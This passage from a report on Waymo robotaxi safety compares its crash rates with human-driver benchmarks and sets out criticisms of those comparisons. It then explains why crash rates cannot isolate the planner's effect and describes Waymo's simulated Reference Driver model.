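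The reductions differ by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag are the closest match to the van scene. Waymo had 9 of these, compared with 13 expected, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The counts include crashes caused by the other driver, so they don't show that Waymo's cars overtake badly.

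Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers use the same basic method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two by Kusano and colleagues. The first, after 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second, after 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in intersection crashes. Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

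### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. They found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

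The difference varied widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher. Across all four cities, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

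Waymo's 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles are enough to estimate that its crash rate is roughly 60% to 76% lower than that of human drivers. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that a handful of Waymo crashes can't support a comparison with millions of human ones, but the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, so the size of the human sample matters little. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count is a better reason for doubt, since they kept only 22% of the 736 reports from all companies.

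Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different roads. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes are less severe at low speeds, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drive. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive, but this doesn't fully correct for any tendency to use slower streets within those areas. Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day.

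The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The advocacy group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. According to a pro-Waymo opinion piece in City Journal, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and the New York drivers had 2.15.

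The order reversed for crashes that caused death or serious injury. Waymo had three in 220 million miles, and the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion. These counts are too small to support the report's claim that Waymo's rate was significantly higher. If both fleets had the same underlying rate, Waymo would have three or more of the 19 crashes over a third of the time.

This comparison also shows how much the baseline matters. The New York fleet's rate of serious crashes is about 0.009 per million miles, less than a twentieth of the benchmark on Waymo's page. Differences in the streets, the drivers and how police classify injuries could contribute to this gap. A fair comparison would need professional drivers in the same cities as Waymo, and Waymo says no public data exist for such drivers.

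Other robotaxi companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that reports crashes. But the mix alone can mislead. By Waymo's figures, front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 48% of Waymo's, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as the benchmark.

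### Why a crash rate doesn't isolate the planner

Road data include crashes that began with a bad plan 8 or 30 seconds earlier, which a 4-second score misses. Waymo's low crash rate therefore puts an upper limit on how much harm all its planner's mistakes have done on the roads where it has driven, including mistakes that led to a crash only after the planning horizon. It doesn't show how many crashes those mistakes caused.

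A crash rate measures the safety of the whole service, of which the planner is only one part. The sensors may detect a pedestrian earlier than a person would, the separate validation layer may block a dangerous trajectory, and a remote worker may give the car information about a confusing scene. Managers may also suspend service in a storm. These protections could keep the crash rate low even if the planner is mediocre, and faulty perception could raise it even if the planner is good.

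The figures also combine many software versions. At Waymo's current rate, 10 million miles would produce about 0.1 serious-injury crashes. A new version that was ten times as dangerous would have a 33% chance of driving that far without such a crash. A general decline in safety would show up sooner in less severe crashes, but a fault that appears only in rare, severe situations could go undetected.

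The record also may not hold in new places. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas and no freeways, so it leaves out both the San Antonio flood and the freeway construction zones that led to the two recalls.

To isolate the planner's effect, engineers can run two planners in the same simulated traffic with the same perception data, or give a planner perfect data, as in *TeraSim*. On the road, they could record how often a plan ended outside the terminal safe set, how often the validation layer stepped in, and how often the car needed its fallback. These events are much more common than crashes, but they would measure safety only if engineers also showed that vehicles with more of them later crash more often.

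### A simulated human as a yardstick

Regulators want automated cars to match a careful and competent driver, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so no one can calculate their crash rate. Waymo instead simulates an attentive driver in the same conflict as its car and compares the outcomes.

Waymo's earlier model represented a driver who is sober and always watching the developing conflict. Waymo (2022) described using it in scenario tests before removing the human driver from its cars, and noted that all real drivers look away from the road at times. This model produced the estimate that an attentive driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

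In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft and described in *Nature Communications*. ReD uses active inference, a theory that people constantly predict what will happen and act to bring about the outcomes they want while reducing uncertainty. Waymo likened ReD to a behavioural crash dummy, according to *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026).

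The theory relies on a measure of surprise. In its standard form, the surprise of an observation $o$ is

$$S(o) = -\ln p(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability the driver gave it beforehand. If a driver thought there was a 1% chance that someone would step out, seeing it happen has a surprise of 4.6. If the driver thought the chance was 50%, the surprise is 0.7. Waymo's researchers told Autonomous Vehicle International that they use surprise to model when a person starts to respond in a conflict. This gives the simulated driver a reaction time that depends on the scene instead of a fixed delay.

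According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), ReD's main advance over the earlier model is that it can reproduce how a person drives leading up to a crash. In principle, it could therefore estimate how fast a careful driver would have approached the queue outside the school, which the 14 mph estimate did not address. The result would depend on the probability that the simulated driver assigns to a child running out. Because Waymo builds both the car and the benchmark, outside researchers would need to check that assumption against how careful people actually drive near schools.
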